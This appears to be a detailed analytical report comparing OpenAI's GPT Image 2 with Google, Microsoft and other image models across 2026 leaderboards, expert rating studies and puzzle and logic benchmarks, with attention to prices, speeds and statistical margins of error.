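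GPT Image 2.6, which also came in Sunburst and Flare versions, was not clearly better than 2.5. In early November, 2.6 Sunburst scored 1,406 ± 13 in text-to-image, below 2.5 Sunburst's 1,429 ± 5. Arena lists 2.6 at the medium quality setting but gives no setting for 2.5, so the two may not have been tested at the same setting. The 2.6 Flare scored 1,384 ± 13, level with GPT Image 2, but cost less. In late November, Arena put its median cost per image in text-to-image at $0.02, compared with $0.04 for GPT Image 2.

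### The standings in November

By late November GPT Image 2 was fourth or fifth on Arena's boards, depending on the task.

| Model | Text-to-image overall, early November | 3D images, 21 November | Art, 29 November | Multi-image editing, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,429 | 1,413 | 1,422 | 1,527 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst (medium) | 1,406 | 1,414 | 1,418 | – |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,398 | 1,384 | 1,391 | 1,475 |
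| MAI-Image-2.7 | – | 1,367 | 1,376 | 1,458 |
| **GPT Image 2 (medium)** | **1,382** | **1,365** | **1,375** | **1,455** |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare (medium) | 1,384 | 1,349 | 1,372 | 1,442 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 1,327 | 1,305 | 1,274 | 1,432 |

Arena's overall listing names only the companies, but vote counts and the order on the other boards make it fairly clear which models are listed. The 3D and art scores come from Arena's text-to-image boards for those categories. Arena still ranked GPT Image 2 only at the medium setting.

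MAI-Image-2.7 is the first model from another company to catch up with GPT Image 2 on these boards. It was one to three points ahead in 3D, art and multi-image editing, which is too little to call a win. In early November it was not yet on the overall text-to-image board. It scored 42 or 43 points higher than MAI-Image-2.6 in art and 3D, and the same gain overall would put it at about 1,373, slightly behind GPT Image 2. MAI-Image-2.7 costs a median of $0.03 per image in multi-image editing, compared with $0.07 for GPT Image 2.

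GPT Image 2's lead over Google's Nano Banana 2.1 depends heavily on the leaderboard. Its largest lead in the four columns was 101 points in art, which predicts that it would win 64% of the votes. Art was the category where GPT Image 2 had improved least at launch, but Nano Banana 2.1 is unusually weak there, scoring 53 points below its overall score. GPT Image 2 led by 60 points in 3D and 55 overall, which predicts 58 to 59% of the votes.

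In multi-image editing, GPT Image 2 led Google's new model by only 23 points, an expected win rate of 53%. Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, Google's models when GPT Image 2 came out, were still 83 and 89 points behind on the same board, almost as far as Nano Banana 2 had been on launch day.

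## Artificial Analysis and smaller voting sites

Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT Image 2 above Google's models, but by a smaller margin than Arena did. In late September 2026, its scores implied that GPT Image 2 would win 57% of votes against Nano Banana 2, compared with about 66% against Google's best model on Arena. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 2 at the high quality setting, which cost three times as much per image as Nano Banana 2.

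### Who writes the prompts, and who votes

Unlike Arena, Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts itself, and during the summer of 2026 it also replaced public voters with a recruited panel.

The text-to-image board launched with more than 45,000 public votes, and Artificial Analysis had made over 700 images with each model, covering portraits, animals, art and other subjects. Public voting continued into June 2026. By late September, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* listed two sources of votes: a panel recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and public votes from before 1 January 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons* described image model scores the same way in mid-October.

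GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 both came out after 1 January, so their scores that autumn used only the panel's votes. The 11,488 public comparisons behind GPT Image 2's June score no longer counted.

By November, Artificial Analysis had changed its rules again. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1, which counts only votes from screened private evaluators on a newer set of prompts. The company writes these prompts to fill a grid of ten uses, such as advertising, film and interface design, and nine abilities, such as text rendering, layout and human anatomy. Every use and ability carries equal weight. On Arena, the mix of prompts depends on what visitors want, and Arena sorts the prompts into categories afterwards.

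Evaluators get short hints about what to look for and can't vote until a minimum time has passed, but they still choose by preference. Artificial Analysis' *Luma UNI 1 Max*, a page about another image model, includes a prompt for a theatre rehearsal with nine people on stage, half in black and the others in blue. No image can match that exactly, because nine people can't be split in half, but evaluators can still pick the one they like better.

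Some of the improvements OpenAI advertised can have little effect on votes under these rules. All the prompts are in English, which limits the benefit of GPT Image 2's gains in Chinese, Hindi and other scripts. The site shows every image as a 1,024-pixel square, so larger sizes and wide layouts don't count.

Every month the company also retires prompts that no longer separate strong models from weak ones. It checks how often the higher-rated model wins on each prompt and flags those where it wins only about half the time. This probably makes the gaps between models slightly wider than they would be on ordinary requests, because voters have clear preferences on the prompts that remain.

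### Why the score fell from 1,339 to 1,171

GPT Image 2 scored 1,339 in June and 1,171 in late September, but the two numbers are on different scales.

Artificial Analysis changed its scale some time after 11 June. On that day, 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave a score of 1,265 for HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, a model from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, and described a ranking based on users' votes. By late September, FLUX.2 [dev], a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, had exactly 1,000 points with a margin of error of zero. Artificial Analysis now fixes that model's score as an anchor and measures all the others from it, which keeps scores from drifting as models join and leave. GPT Image 2 scored 1,171, which is 171 points above FLUX.2 [dev] and means it would be expected to win 73% of the votes between them.

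A new baseline alone would have lowered every score by the same amount. The actual falls were very uneven:

| Model | June 2026 | Late September 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1,339 | 1,171 | 168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1,265 | 1,105 | 160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1,265 | 1,020 | 245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,255 | 1,124 | 131 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic), from NVIDIA | 1,230 | 993 | 237 |
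| ERNIE Image, from Baidu | 1,167 | 913 | 254 |

HiDream's model was ten points ahead of Nano Banana 2 with the public but 104 points behind it with the panel. The rankings had therefore changed along with the scale, presumably because different people were voting and perhaps because they saw different prompts.

GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 shrank from 84 points to 47. Its lead over GPT Image 1.5 fell only from 74 to 66, and its lead over ERNIE Image grew from 172 to 258. The gap with Nano Banana 2 narrowed mostly because that model did better with the panel against nearly every other model.

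By late September GPT Image 2 was also in third place, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst with 1,195 points and GPT Image 2.5 Flare with 1,189. At those scores, each newer model would be expected to win about 53% of votes against GPT Image 2. Artificial Analysis tested both newer models at the "max" setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, Flare has two settings, "xhigh" and "max", above "high", the top setting for GPT Image 2. Artificial Analysis thus compared each model at its most expensive setting.

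GPT Image 2's score had risen to 1,197 by late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT Image 2 (high) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*. The 26-point increase may come from the newer prompts and vote-counting rules. It gave GPT Image 2 a larger lead over FLUX.2 [dev], but Nano Banana 2 may have gained as much.

### Do the two sites agree?

GPT Image 2 ranked ahead of every Google model available in September on both sites, but the size of its lead differed. The table compares the gaps from roughly the same months, with GPT Image 2's predicted share of votes in brackets.

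| GPT Image 2's lead over | Artificial Analysis (high) | Arena (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's best model, June | 84 (62%) | 115 (66%) |
| Google's best model, late summer | 47 (57%) | 119 (66%) |
| GPT Image 1.5, June | 74 (60%) | 142 (69%) |
| MAI-Image-2.6, early autumn | 23 (53%) | 52 (57%) |

Chance can't explain why GPT Image 2's late-summer lead over Nano Banana 2 was smaller on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. On Artificial Analysis, the margin of error was 9 points for GPT Image 2 and 8 for Nano Banana 2, or about 12 for the gap between them. The lead there was therefore probably between 35 and 59 points, far below Arena's 119.

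The quality settings don't explain the difference either. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 2 at high quality, which costs four times as much as the medium quality used on Arena, so if the setting mattered to voters, Artificial Analysis should have found the larger lead. Model Perspective describes Arena's GPT Image 1.5 entry as the high version. If that is right, Arena's voters preferred medium-quality images from GPT Image 2 to high-quality images from GPT Image 1.5 by a wide margin, while Artificial Analysis compared both models at high quality and found about half the gap.

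Neither site ranked GPT Image 2 at both medium and high settings, so it is uncertain how much the high setting adds. *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*, a small side-by-side test by SimpleMetrics, found that medium gave cleaner detail, better layouts and better text than low. High looked the most polished in some scenes, but SimpleMetrics considered medium the best value. If most people see little difference between medium and high, the two sites tested nearly the same thing.

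GPT Image 2's lead over Google's best model was 60% smaller on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. Careless voting on Artificial Analysis may explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it. Random choices push win rates towards 50%, so they should shrink large and small leads in similar proportion. But GPT Image 2's lead over Microsoft's older MAI-Image-2 was only about a fifth smaller, at 162 points on Artificial Analysis in September compared with 201 on Arena in June.

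The most likely remaining causes are differences in the prompts and in who judges the images. Arena's visitors may ask more often for the kinds of image GPT Image 2 does best, and someone who wrote a prompt may notice a missing detail that a paid rater who didn't write it would overlook. These effects are hard to separate without the votes for individual prompts.

### Image editing

GPT Image 2 did worse in editing on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. Before GPT Image 2 was released, GPT Image 1.5 led the editing board with 1,268 points, ahead of Nano Banana Pro at 1,250 and Nano Banana 2 at 1,233, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*.

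In early May, two weeks after GPT Image 2's release, GPT Image 1.5 still led Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* with a score of 1,270, and GPT Image 2 was not in the top five. Artificial Analysis had probably not added it yet, because by September it had a higher score than every model in May's top five.

The late-September board placed GPT Image 2 fifth:

| Place | Model | Score | Price per 1,000 images |
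|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1,181 | $210.70 |
| 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | 1,162 | $210.70 |
| 3 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,135 | $38.90 |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1,125 | $19.50 |
| **5** | **GPT Image 2 (high)** | **1,122** | **$211.00** |
| 6 | Muse Image, from Meta | 1,117 | $10.00 |
| 8 | Nano Banana 2 | 1,108 | $67.00 |
| 13 | Nano Banana Pro | 1,099 | $134.00 |

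All these scores have a margin of error of 8 points, so the order of the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place is uncertain. GPT Image 2's 14-point lead over Nano Banana 2 is probably real but tiny, equivalent to winning 52% of the votes between them. In May, Arena's voters put it 80 points ahead of Google's best editing model, equivalent to winning 61%.

The order of GPT Image 2 and MAI-Image-2.6 also differs between the sites. Microsoft's model was 13 points ahead on Artificial Analysis in September, but it was 43 points behind when it entered Arena's single-image editing board in August.

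Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as editing. Artificial Analysis tests local changes that should leave the rest of the picture alone, such as removing an object, repairing a damaged photo or altering a sign. It plans a separate test for making new pictures from reference images. A model that redraws the whole scene attractively could do well on Arena, where visitors set their own tasks, but lose votes on Artificial Analysis, where leaving the rest of the picture unchanged matters more.

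### Price and speed

At the high setting, GPT Image 2 was one of the most expensive models on either board. Artificial Analysis lists it at $211 per 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, compared with $67 for Nano Banana 2 and $134 for Nano Banana Pro. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, which scored only 23 points lower in text-to-image, cost $38.90.

GPT Image 2's medium setting cost $53 per 1,000 images in August, according to the web guide *GPT Image 2*. That was $14 less than Nano Banana 2, and Arena's voters preferred its images. OpenAI also halves its prices for jobs submitted in batches.

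Larger images cost more. The programmer Simon Willison made a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel image at the high-quality setting. It used 13,342 output tokens, the units OpenAI bills by, and cost about 40 cents at $30 per million tokens. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) calls 4K output at this price a "cost trap" and recommends making a low-quality image and enlarging it with other software for one to three cents.

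GPT Image 2 was also slow. Everypixel, which sells image tools, waited 40 to 90 seconds for each image in its test on 18 May, mostly at the high setting. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) includes ratings from professionals, who found GPT Image 2 precise but slower and Nano Banana 2 better suited to trying out many versions quickly.

On 11 September, Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI's next model, GPT Image 2.5, took less than half as long as GPT Image 2 at the same price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts* (2026) reprinted the statement. Artificial Analysis measures speed by requesting an image every two hours and taking the median time over three days, including the download.

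### BudgetPixel and LLM Stats

BudgetPixel, which sells image generation, runs a much smaller blind vote. Its *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026) ranks the model third of 25 on 12 October, when the site retired it from voting. The model's rating was 1,577 from 3,879 votes, with a range of 1,565 to 1,588. The average is 1,500, according to BudgetPixel's *Arena prompts and methodology*.

BudgetPixel supplies some of the test prompts, and paying members can add one a day. Members earn credits for voting, which gives them a reason to click quickly. The site tries to detect careless voting by including pairs of images where most people clearly prefer one, and it discounts voters who keep choosing the other. BudgetPixel sells access to the models it ranks, so its results are minor evidence.

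BudgetPixel uses default settings and charges six cents for a GPT Image 2 picture, close to OpenAI's price for medium quality, so its voters probably saw medium-quality images or something similar. The median wait was 59.3 seconds, which suggests the model was slow even below the high setting. One picture of a yoga class took more than seven minutes.

GPT Image 2 ranked first in glamour photography but ninth of 24 in prompt adherence, where voters are supposed to check that every object is present, in the right number and place. Its low rank comes largely from prompts that describe a simple arrangement of objects, such as six pears in three colours. It averaged 33% of the votes on the eleven published prompts of this kind, which all begin with "Exactly", and received 7% on the pears. It averaged 58% on the ten other prompts with published results, which include crowded scenes and multi-panel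 stories.

These results may mean that GPT Image 2 miscounts or misplaces objects, or that voters preferred the look of other models' pictures. If both models in a pair draw six pears correctly, for example, voters can only choose by appearance. The vote shares can't distinguish between these explanations.

BudgetPixel's direct comparison of GPT Image 2 and GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst agrees better with the larger sites' results. GPT Image 2 won 129 votes, lost 166 and tied 39, a share of about 44%. With so few votes, the margin of error is around five percentage points, so the result is consistent with both Arena's 43% and Artificial Analysis's 47%.

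LLM Stats' *Best AI for Image Generation in 2026* (2026) reports a similar small vote, in which GPT Image 2 came first of ten models on 14,244 votes. It also warns that the model has a recognisable house style. If so, regular voters on any of these sites may sometimes know which picture is OpenAI's before they choose.

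## Ratings by trained annotators and working professionals

GPT Image 2 also came first when researchers recruited people to score pictures against set criteria. In a May 2026 study, expert reviewers gave it 9.10 out of 10, compared with 8.71 for Nano Banana 2 and 8.63 for Nano Banana Pro. In August, trained raters put it slightly ahead of Nano Banana Pro at combining several pictures into one. These results are a useful check on Arena's, because a model that OpenAI had tuned to please Arena's visitors would not necessarily please other judges.

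### How Qwen-Image-Bench rates a picture

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 1,000 prompts. Language models drafted each prompt in Chinese and English, and professional artists then threw out weak drafts and rewrote others. The prompts cover 17 areas of creative work, and half are short and half are long.

In the study, 80 annotators with art-school degrees checked pictures against a list of 56 points, marking each relevant point as a fail, a pass or excellent. They worked blind, and at least three of them checked each picture. Li and colleagues used their marks on more than 130,000 pictures to train an automated judge.

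Senior reviewers then gave pictures an overall mark from 1 to 10 in each of five dimensions. The table shows the average marks.

| Dimension | What it includes | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Lead over Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | sharpness, lack of flaws, plausible physics | 9.48 | 8.87 | 8.79 | 0.61 |
| Aesthetics | lighting, colour, style, anatomy | 9.19 | 8.67 | 8.65 | 0.52 |
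| Alignment | match with the prompt, such as numbers and positions | 8.96 | 8.76 | 8.65 | 0.20 |
| Real-world fidelity | accurate objects, animals and information graphics | 8.80 | 8.64 | 8.45 | 0.16 |
| Creative generation | design, storytelling, text | 8.78 | 8.48 | 8.46 | 0.30 |
| **Overall** | | **9.10** | **8.71** | **8.63** | **0.39** |

GPT Image 2 led Nano Banana 2 in every dimension, with its largest lead in quality and its smallest in real-world fidelity. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. If a model's marks typically vary by about 1.5 points from picture to picture, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be about 0.13 points over 1,000 prompts. The lead in quality is far larger than that, but the one in real-world fidelity is only just larger.

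The modest lead in creative generation is surprising, because that dimension includes text, where Arena's votes suggest GPT Image 2 had improved most. It also includes storyboards, product design and fashion, so averaging could hide a large lead in text.

The reviewers also may not have judged each dimension entirely separately. Most models got similar scores on all five, such as GPT Image 1.5, whose scores range from 7.25 to 7.64. A reviewer who likes a picture may rate it higher on every dimension. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the order of the dimensions.

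### The automated judge's scores

The automated judge scores a picture on each check, giving 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for an excellent result, then averages the scores. A picture that passes every check but excels at none would score 60.

*LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the judge's scores in both languages to compare them with those of its own open model. Its scores for the Chinese prompts are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so they are not a second test.

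| Model | Senior reviewers, 1 to 10 | Judge, Chinese prompts | Judge, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.10 | 64.69 | 65.23 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 8.71 | 59.82 | 59.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.63 | 59.45 | 59.33 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 7.43 | 59.65 | 60.42 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 6.99 | 57.84 | 57.90 |

GPT Image 2 is first in all three columns. On the Chinese prompts, its lead over Nano Banana 2 was again smallest in real-world fidelity (3.1 points), but it was largest in creative generation (8.2 points) rather than quality. On the English prompts, its lead in creative generation was 10.9 points.

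The judge's scores in individual areas help explain GPT Image 2's creative lead. It scored above 90 for graphic design and game design, and above 84 for text layout, storyboards and infographics. In game design it scored 91.8, while the next three models scored around 80. The 18 models differed most in text accuracy.

A score of 9.10 out of 10 doesn't mean a model's pictures are nearly perfect. In the same ratings, no model scored above 21 for anatomy or above 32 for physical logic, and the best scores for objects, animals and contact between things were all below 44. *Beyond Basic Generation*, a summary from Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba laboratory behind the Qwen models, reports that these five weaknesses were the same in both languages. A reviewer giving one mark for a whole picture can forgive a strange hand that would earn the picture zero on the anatomy check.

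### Was GPT Image 1.5 close to Google's models?

The reviewers and the judge disagree most noticeably about OpenAI's older model, GPT Image 1.5. The reviewers scored it 1.28 points below Nano Banana 2, which is 19% of the range between the best and worst of the 18 models. The judge scored it only 0.17 points below on the Chinese prompts, or 1% of the corresponding range, and slightly above on the English ones.

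Li and colleagues report that the judge's ranking agrees closely with the reviewers', with a rank correlation of 0.92 on the Chinese prompts and 0.90 on the English ones. The formula for this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It takes no account of how far apart the scores are. On the Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, and GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, which swap third and fourth place, contribute only 2 of that. The judge can therefore reach 0.92 while missing a gap of more than a point between leading models.

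Public votes look more like the judge's scores than the reviewers' ratings. In early June, GPT Image 2 led Google's best model by 115 points on Arena, while GPT Image 1.5 trailed that Google model by only 27. The reviewers' ratings showed a small gap between GPT Image 2 and Google's models and a large one below them.

The reviewers' scale may explain part of this. It stops at 10, so a model averaging 8.71 can't be beaten by much, and the marks may understate GPT Image 2's lead. That wouldn't explain GPT Image 1.5's low marks, but its colour might. According to Everypixel, earlier OpenAI models, including GPT Image 1.5, gave pictures a warm yellow tint, and GPT Image 2 doesn't. A tint on every picture could lower reviewers' marks on all five dimensions without making the pictures fail many of the judge's specific checks.

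Alibaba, which made the benchmark, also has a commercial interest in the results because it develops three of the ranked models. Its best, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth with both the reviewers and the judge, so there is little sign of favouritism. Alibaba has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Google. But it chose the dimensions and the prompts, and different choices could have changed the size of the gaps between the models.

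### Combining several pictures

In *MIEScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on editing jobs that use at least two source pictures, such as putting a person from one photo into the background of another. The 3,000 jobs cover 16 tasks. Nano Banana Pro was the only Google model in the test. The researchers work at two Chinese universities and the phone maker Vivo.

The raters trained with examples and had to pass a test before they began. They worked in a laboratory and scored each result on visual quality, how well it followed the instruction, and how well it preserved what mattered in the source pictures.

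Some people mark more generously than others, so Xu and colleagues converted each mark into a number *z*, its distance from that rater's average in standard deviations. They then put it on a new scale:

score = 100 × (z + 3) / 6

A score of 50 means that a picture was average for the people who rated it, and one standard deviation is worth about 17 points. The overall score combines the three criteria by multiplication, with slightly more weight on the instruction:

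overall = quality^0.3 × instruction^0.4 × preservation^0.3

| Criterion | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.88 | 52.72 | 5.16 |
| Following the instruction | 59.93 | 59.04 | 0.89 |
| Preserving the sources | 60.51 | 59.10 | 1.41 |
| **Overall** | **58.70** | **56.18** | **2.52** |

Most of GPT Image 2's lead came from visual quality. Nano Banana Pro ranked second overall but only fifth in visual quality, behind two versions of ByteDance's Seedream and Alibaba's Wan2.7-Image. It was nearly as good as GPT Image 2 at following instructions.

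GPT Image 2 had a higher overall score than Nano Banana Pro in all 16 tasks and the highest of any model in 15. In the other task, physical understanding, Wan2.7-Image scored 47.15 and GPT Image 2 scored 46.80. That task covers things like shadows, reflections and gravity. GPT Image 2's largest lead over Nano Banana Pro was 61.42 to 55.68 in text composition, which means adding words from one picture to another.

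Nano Banana Pro did better on at least one criterion in six tasks. In the table, GPT Image 2's score comes first in each pair, and bold marks the pairs that Nano Banana Pro won.

| Task | Following the instruction | Preserving the sources | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replacement | **58.72 / 60.25** | **62.86 / 67.21** | 56.03 / 46.85 | 58.58 / 57.31 |
| Text style | **56.32 / 57.44** | **57.24 / 57.57** | 62.25 / 58.12 | 57.58 / 57.03 |
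| Object composition | **61.53 / 64.59** | 69.84 / 68.28 | 56.64 / 50.55 | 62.00 / 60.59 |
| Attribute transfer | **61.76 / 61.97** | 57.47 / 52.41 | 55.88 / 50.67 | 57.88 / 54.66 |
| Story generation | 55.62 / 53.28 | **51.30 / 56.47** | 60.04 / 58.23 | 54.33 / 52.49 |
| Spatial composition | 62.17 / 59.53 | **51.74 / 54.91** | 54.98 / 47.63 | 58.76 / 58.04 |

In object replacement, which means swapping an object in one picture for an object from another, Nano Banana Pro was better both at making the swap and at preserving the originals. GPT Image 2 still scored higher overall because its pictures looked much better, and visual quality counted for 30% of the total. By a rough calculation from the averages, Nano Banana Pro would have led if visual quality had counted for less than about a fifth. A shop that needs its exact product in a new scene might reasonably choose Google's model.

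Many of the gaps between models on individual tasks are too small to be certain. If the jobs are split evenly among the tasks, each task has fewer than 190. With a typical spread of ten points between pictures, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be about two points. GPT Image 2's overall lead is 1.3 points in object replacement and 0.6 in text style.

The paper also gives two different numbers of raters per picture, 15 in the main text and five in the supplement. Fifteen matches the reported total of 1.62 million marks, but the supplement reports 650 working hours for the whole process. If those are hours of individual work, 15 raters would each have had about four seconds per picture to give all three marks, while five would have had 13 seconds. Five seems more believable, unless several people worked during each counted hour.

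The raters saw every result at 512 by 512 pixels. Small lettering and fine texture are hard to judge at that size, so the raters may have missed some of GPT Image 2's strengths and mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also compared the raters' scores with those of general-purpose AI models. On individual pictures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores. When they averaged its scores for each of the 12 image models, the correlation rose to 0.97. An automated judge can thus rank image models almost as people do, even though its scores for individual pictures often differ from theirs.

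### Professionals and real photographs

Everypixel, which sells image tools, has run two smaller tests with people who make commercial images for a living. Its articles link to an app where readers can use the models it reviews.

In the first test, in May, a creative director, an art director, a designer and a photographer independently scored 34 pictures by GPT Image 2 on six criteria. According to Everypixel, the model averaged 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt, the highest score the company had recorded. In nine of 13 categories, at least three of the four reviewers judged the results ready for commercial use without retouching. The test included no other model, so it can't show whether a Google model would have done as well.

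A picture of a Tokyo street market with dozens of people got the lowest published score, 6.9. The designer gave it 1 out of 10 on all six criteria because the people in the distance looked almost identical and some faces were distorted. The other three raters must have averaged about 8.9, but only one of the four thought the picture was usable. Everypixel concluded that the model can't reliably make crowd scenes and that further editing doesn't fix them. This is compatible with the BudgetPixel votes, where GPT Image 2 did well on a group of prompts that included crowded scenes, because a crowd can be good enough to beat another model's and still be unusable in an advertisement.

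Everypixel reported that every picture containing text was ready for use, but its own scores include an exception. Only two of the four professionals were satisfied with a video thumbnail listed under text and typography, and the required majority was three.

In the second test, a blind comparison in August, thirteen professionals made 863 choices between pairs of pictures of 48 commercial scenes. The pictures came from GPT Image 2, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Klein 9B and real photographers. Rebules, who wrote up the results for Everypixel in September, reports that GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall. But neither had a clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. Asked which looked more plausible as a photograph, they chose the real one 51.7% of the time, well within the margin of error of an even split.

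The two results can differ because the overall ranking, like Arena's, also uses indirect evidence, here from comparisons with the other two models.

The lack of a clear winner doesn't prove that the two were equally good. If the choices were divided evenly among the six possible pairings of the four image sources, each pairing would have about 144 choices, and the margin of error on a share near 50% would be about eight percentage points. The professionals could have preferred either of the two by 55% to 45% without the test detecting it.

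The blind test did not include Google's models. Rebules's advice on them, such as using Nano Banana Pro for fine detail and consistent results, comes from separate reviews. She concludes that no single model is best and that professionals may need several. The evidence reasonably supports this conclusion, but it also benefits a company that offers many models in one app.

### More pictures can't replace more people

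Scoring each criterion separately shows differences that an open vote can't, such as Nano Banana Pro following the instruction more closely in object replacement. A panel can also compare generated images with photographs, as Everypixel did.

The weakness of a small panel is that its members' tastes don't average out. Suppose that *P* people make *N* choices between two models. The standard error of the result is roughly

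√(s² / P + 0.25 / N)

where *s* measures how much the people differ in how often they prefer one model. Extra pictures reduce only the second part. If the professionals' preferences differ by about ten percentage points, a panel of 13 has a margin of at least five points however many pictures it sees, and a panel of four has a margin of about ten. Such a panel could confirm a two-to-one preference, like the one Arena's voters had for GPT Image 2 over Google's best model in June. It couldn't confirm the 57% that Artificial Analysis's scores implied in September with much confidence, or the 53% predicted for closer rivals.

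All three groups did their ratings before Google's Nano Banana 2.1 reached Arena in October. Public votes are so far the only human ratings that compare GPT Image 2 with that model.

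## Benchmark tests of making images from text

GPT Image 2 did worse in tests with right and wrong answers than in votes and ratings. Google's Nano Banana Pro clearly beat it at following logical rules and on a set of very hard prompts, and Nano Banana 2 narrowly beat it at visual puzzles. GPT Image 2 beat Nano Banana Pro on exam diagrams and on two of three measures of scientific illustration.

Several of these benchmarks report strict accuracy, the share of items on which an image meets every requirement. None of the researchers describes using ChatGPT's thinking mode, so the results seem to show what the image model can do alone.

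### Visual puzzles

*GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) tested three image models on 2,005 puzzles that are solved by drawing. The model receives a picture of a puzzle and an instruction, such as to draw a path through a maze, and has to return the same picture with the solution in it. The 12 types of puzzle count equally towards an overall score out of 100.

One type is an equation made of matchsticks, with digits shaped like those on a pocket calculator. Suppose the picture shows 6 + 4 = 4, and the model must move one stick to make the equation true. It can move the middle stick of the 6 to the gap at the digit's upper right, which gives 0 + 4 = 4. It can also move the upright stick of the plus sign to that gap, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. Either picture earns 100 points. A picture of 5 + 4 = 9 earns nothing, although the sum is right, because it has 19 sticks and the puzzle had 18. Moving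 too many sticks or drawing an illegible digit also earns nothing.

GPT Image 2 solved one of the 300 matchstick puzzles, Nano Banana 2 solved nine, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro solved 32. Zhao and colleagues often saw answers that were true equations but had the wrong number of sticks.

The other types allow partial credit:

| Puzzle type | Puzzles | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 |
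|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78 | 96.15 | 72.22 | 60.26 |
| Board games | 300 | 66.69 | 44.60 | 42.03 |
| Views of a 3D object | 90 | 53.09 | 49.04 | 50.51 |
| Nonograms (grids filled in from number clues) | 150 | 49.78 | 36.89 | 29.11 |
| Tangrams | 150 | 45.78 | 16.22 | 17.55 |
| Visual proofs in mathematics | 295 | 38.01 | 38.74 | 35.74 |
| Easy mazes | 64 | 33.33 | 29.68 | 29.68 |
| Medium mazes | 64 | 31.77 | 31.77 | 30.21 |
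| Hard mazes | 64 | 28.64 | 29.16 | 28.64 |
| Pattern completion | 394 | 30.89 | 19.80 | 15.14 |
| Matchsticks | 300 | 10.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Spatial construction | 56 | 2.07 | 17.26 | 13.69 |
| **Overall** | **2,005** | **40.57** | **32.37** | **29.41** |

GPT Image 2 did not lead on any type of puzzle, though it beat Nano Banana 2 on tangrams and 3D views. More than half of its overall deficit to Nano Banana 2 came from Sudokus and nonograms. The models' scores on mazes were close. The judge gave each maze zero to three points, and a model that got one point on every maze would score 33.

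Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the pictures, with a program to check the Sudokus and nonograms. Zhao and colleagues also scored them by hand, giving Seedream 37.51 overall, Nano Banana 2 29.69 and GPT Image 2 26.47. Gemini's scores were about three points higher for each model, so it doesn't seem to have favoured Google's. Across the 36 combinations of model and puzzle type, its average scores correlated at 0.91 with the human ones.

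The gap between GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 is small, at three points. If scores vary by about 30 points from puzzle to puzzle, the margin of error on the gap is a little over two points. Zhao and colleagues generated one picture per puzzle and don't give a quality setting in their description of the experiment.

### Logical rules and counting

Nano Banana Pro had a much larger lead in a test of simple scenes. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) has 509 prompts for pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gives the number of objects, from three to nine, and one, three or six rules, such as that every cube must have a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers split the pictures between them and labelled the objects, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. A program then checked the labels against the rules.

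| Requirement | GPT Image 2 (low) | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One rule and the right number of objects | 58% | 85% |
| One rule, ignoring the number of objects | 83% | 89% |
| Three rules and the right number of objects | 20% | 48% |
| Six rules and the right number of objects | 0% | 20% |

Miscounting explains most of the gap on single rules, which shrinks from 27 points to six when the scoring ignores the number of objects. GPT Image 2 also had trouble with rules that apply to a whole group. It satisfied rules like the one about cubes and spheres 20% of the time, compared with 67% for Nano Banana Pro.

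Some prompts contained contradictory rules, and the models were instructed to return an empty scene for these. Nano Banana Pro did so for 23% of them and GPT Image 2 for at most 1%.

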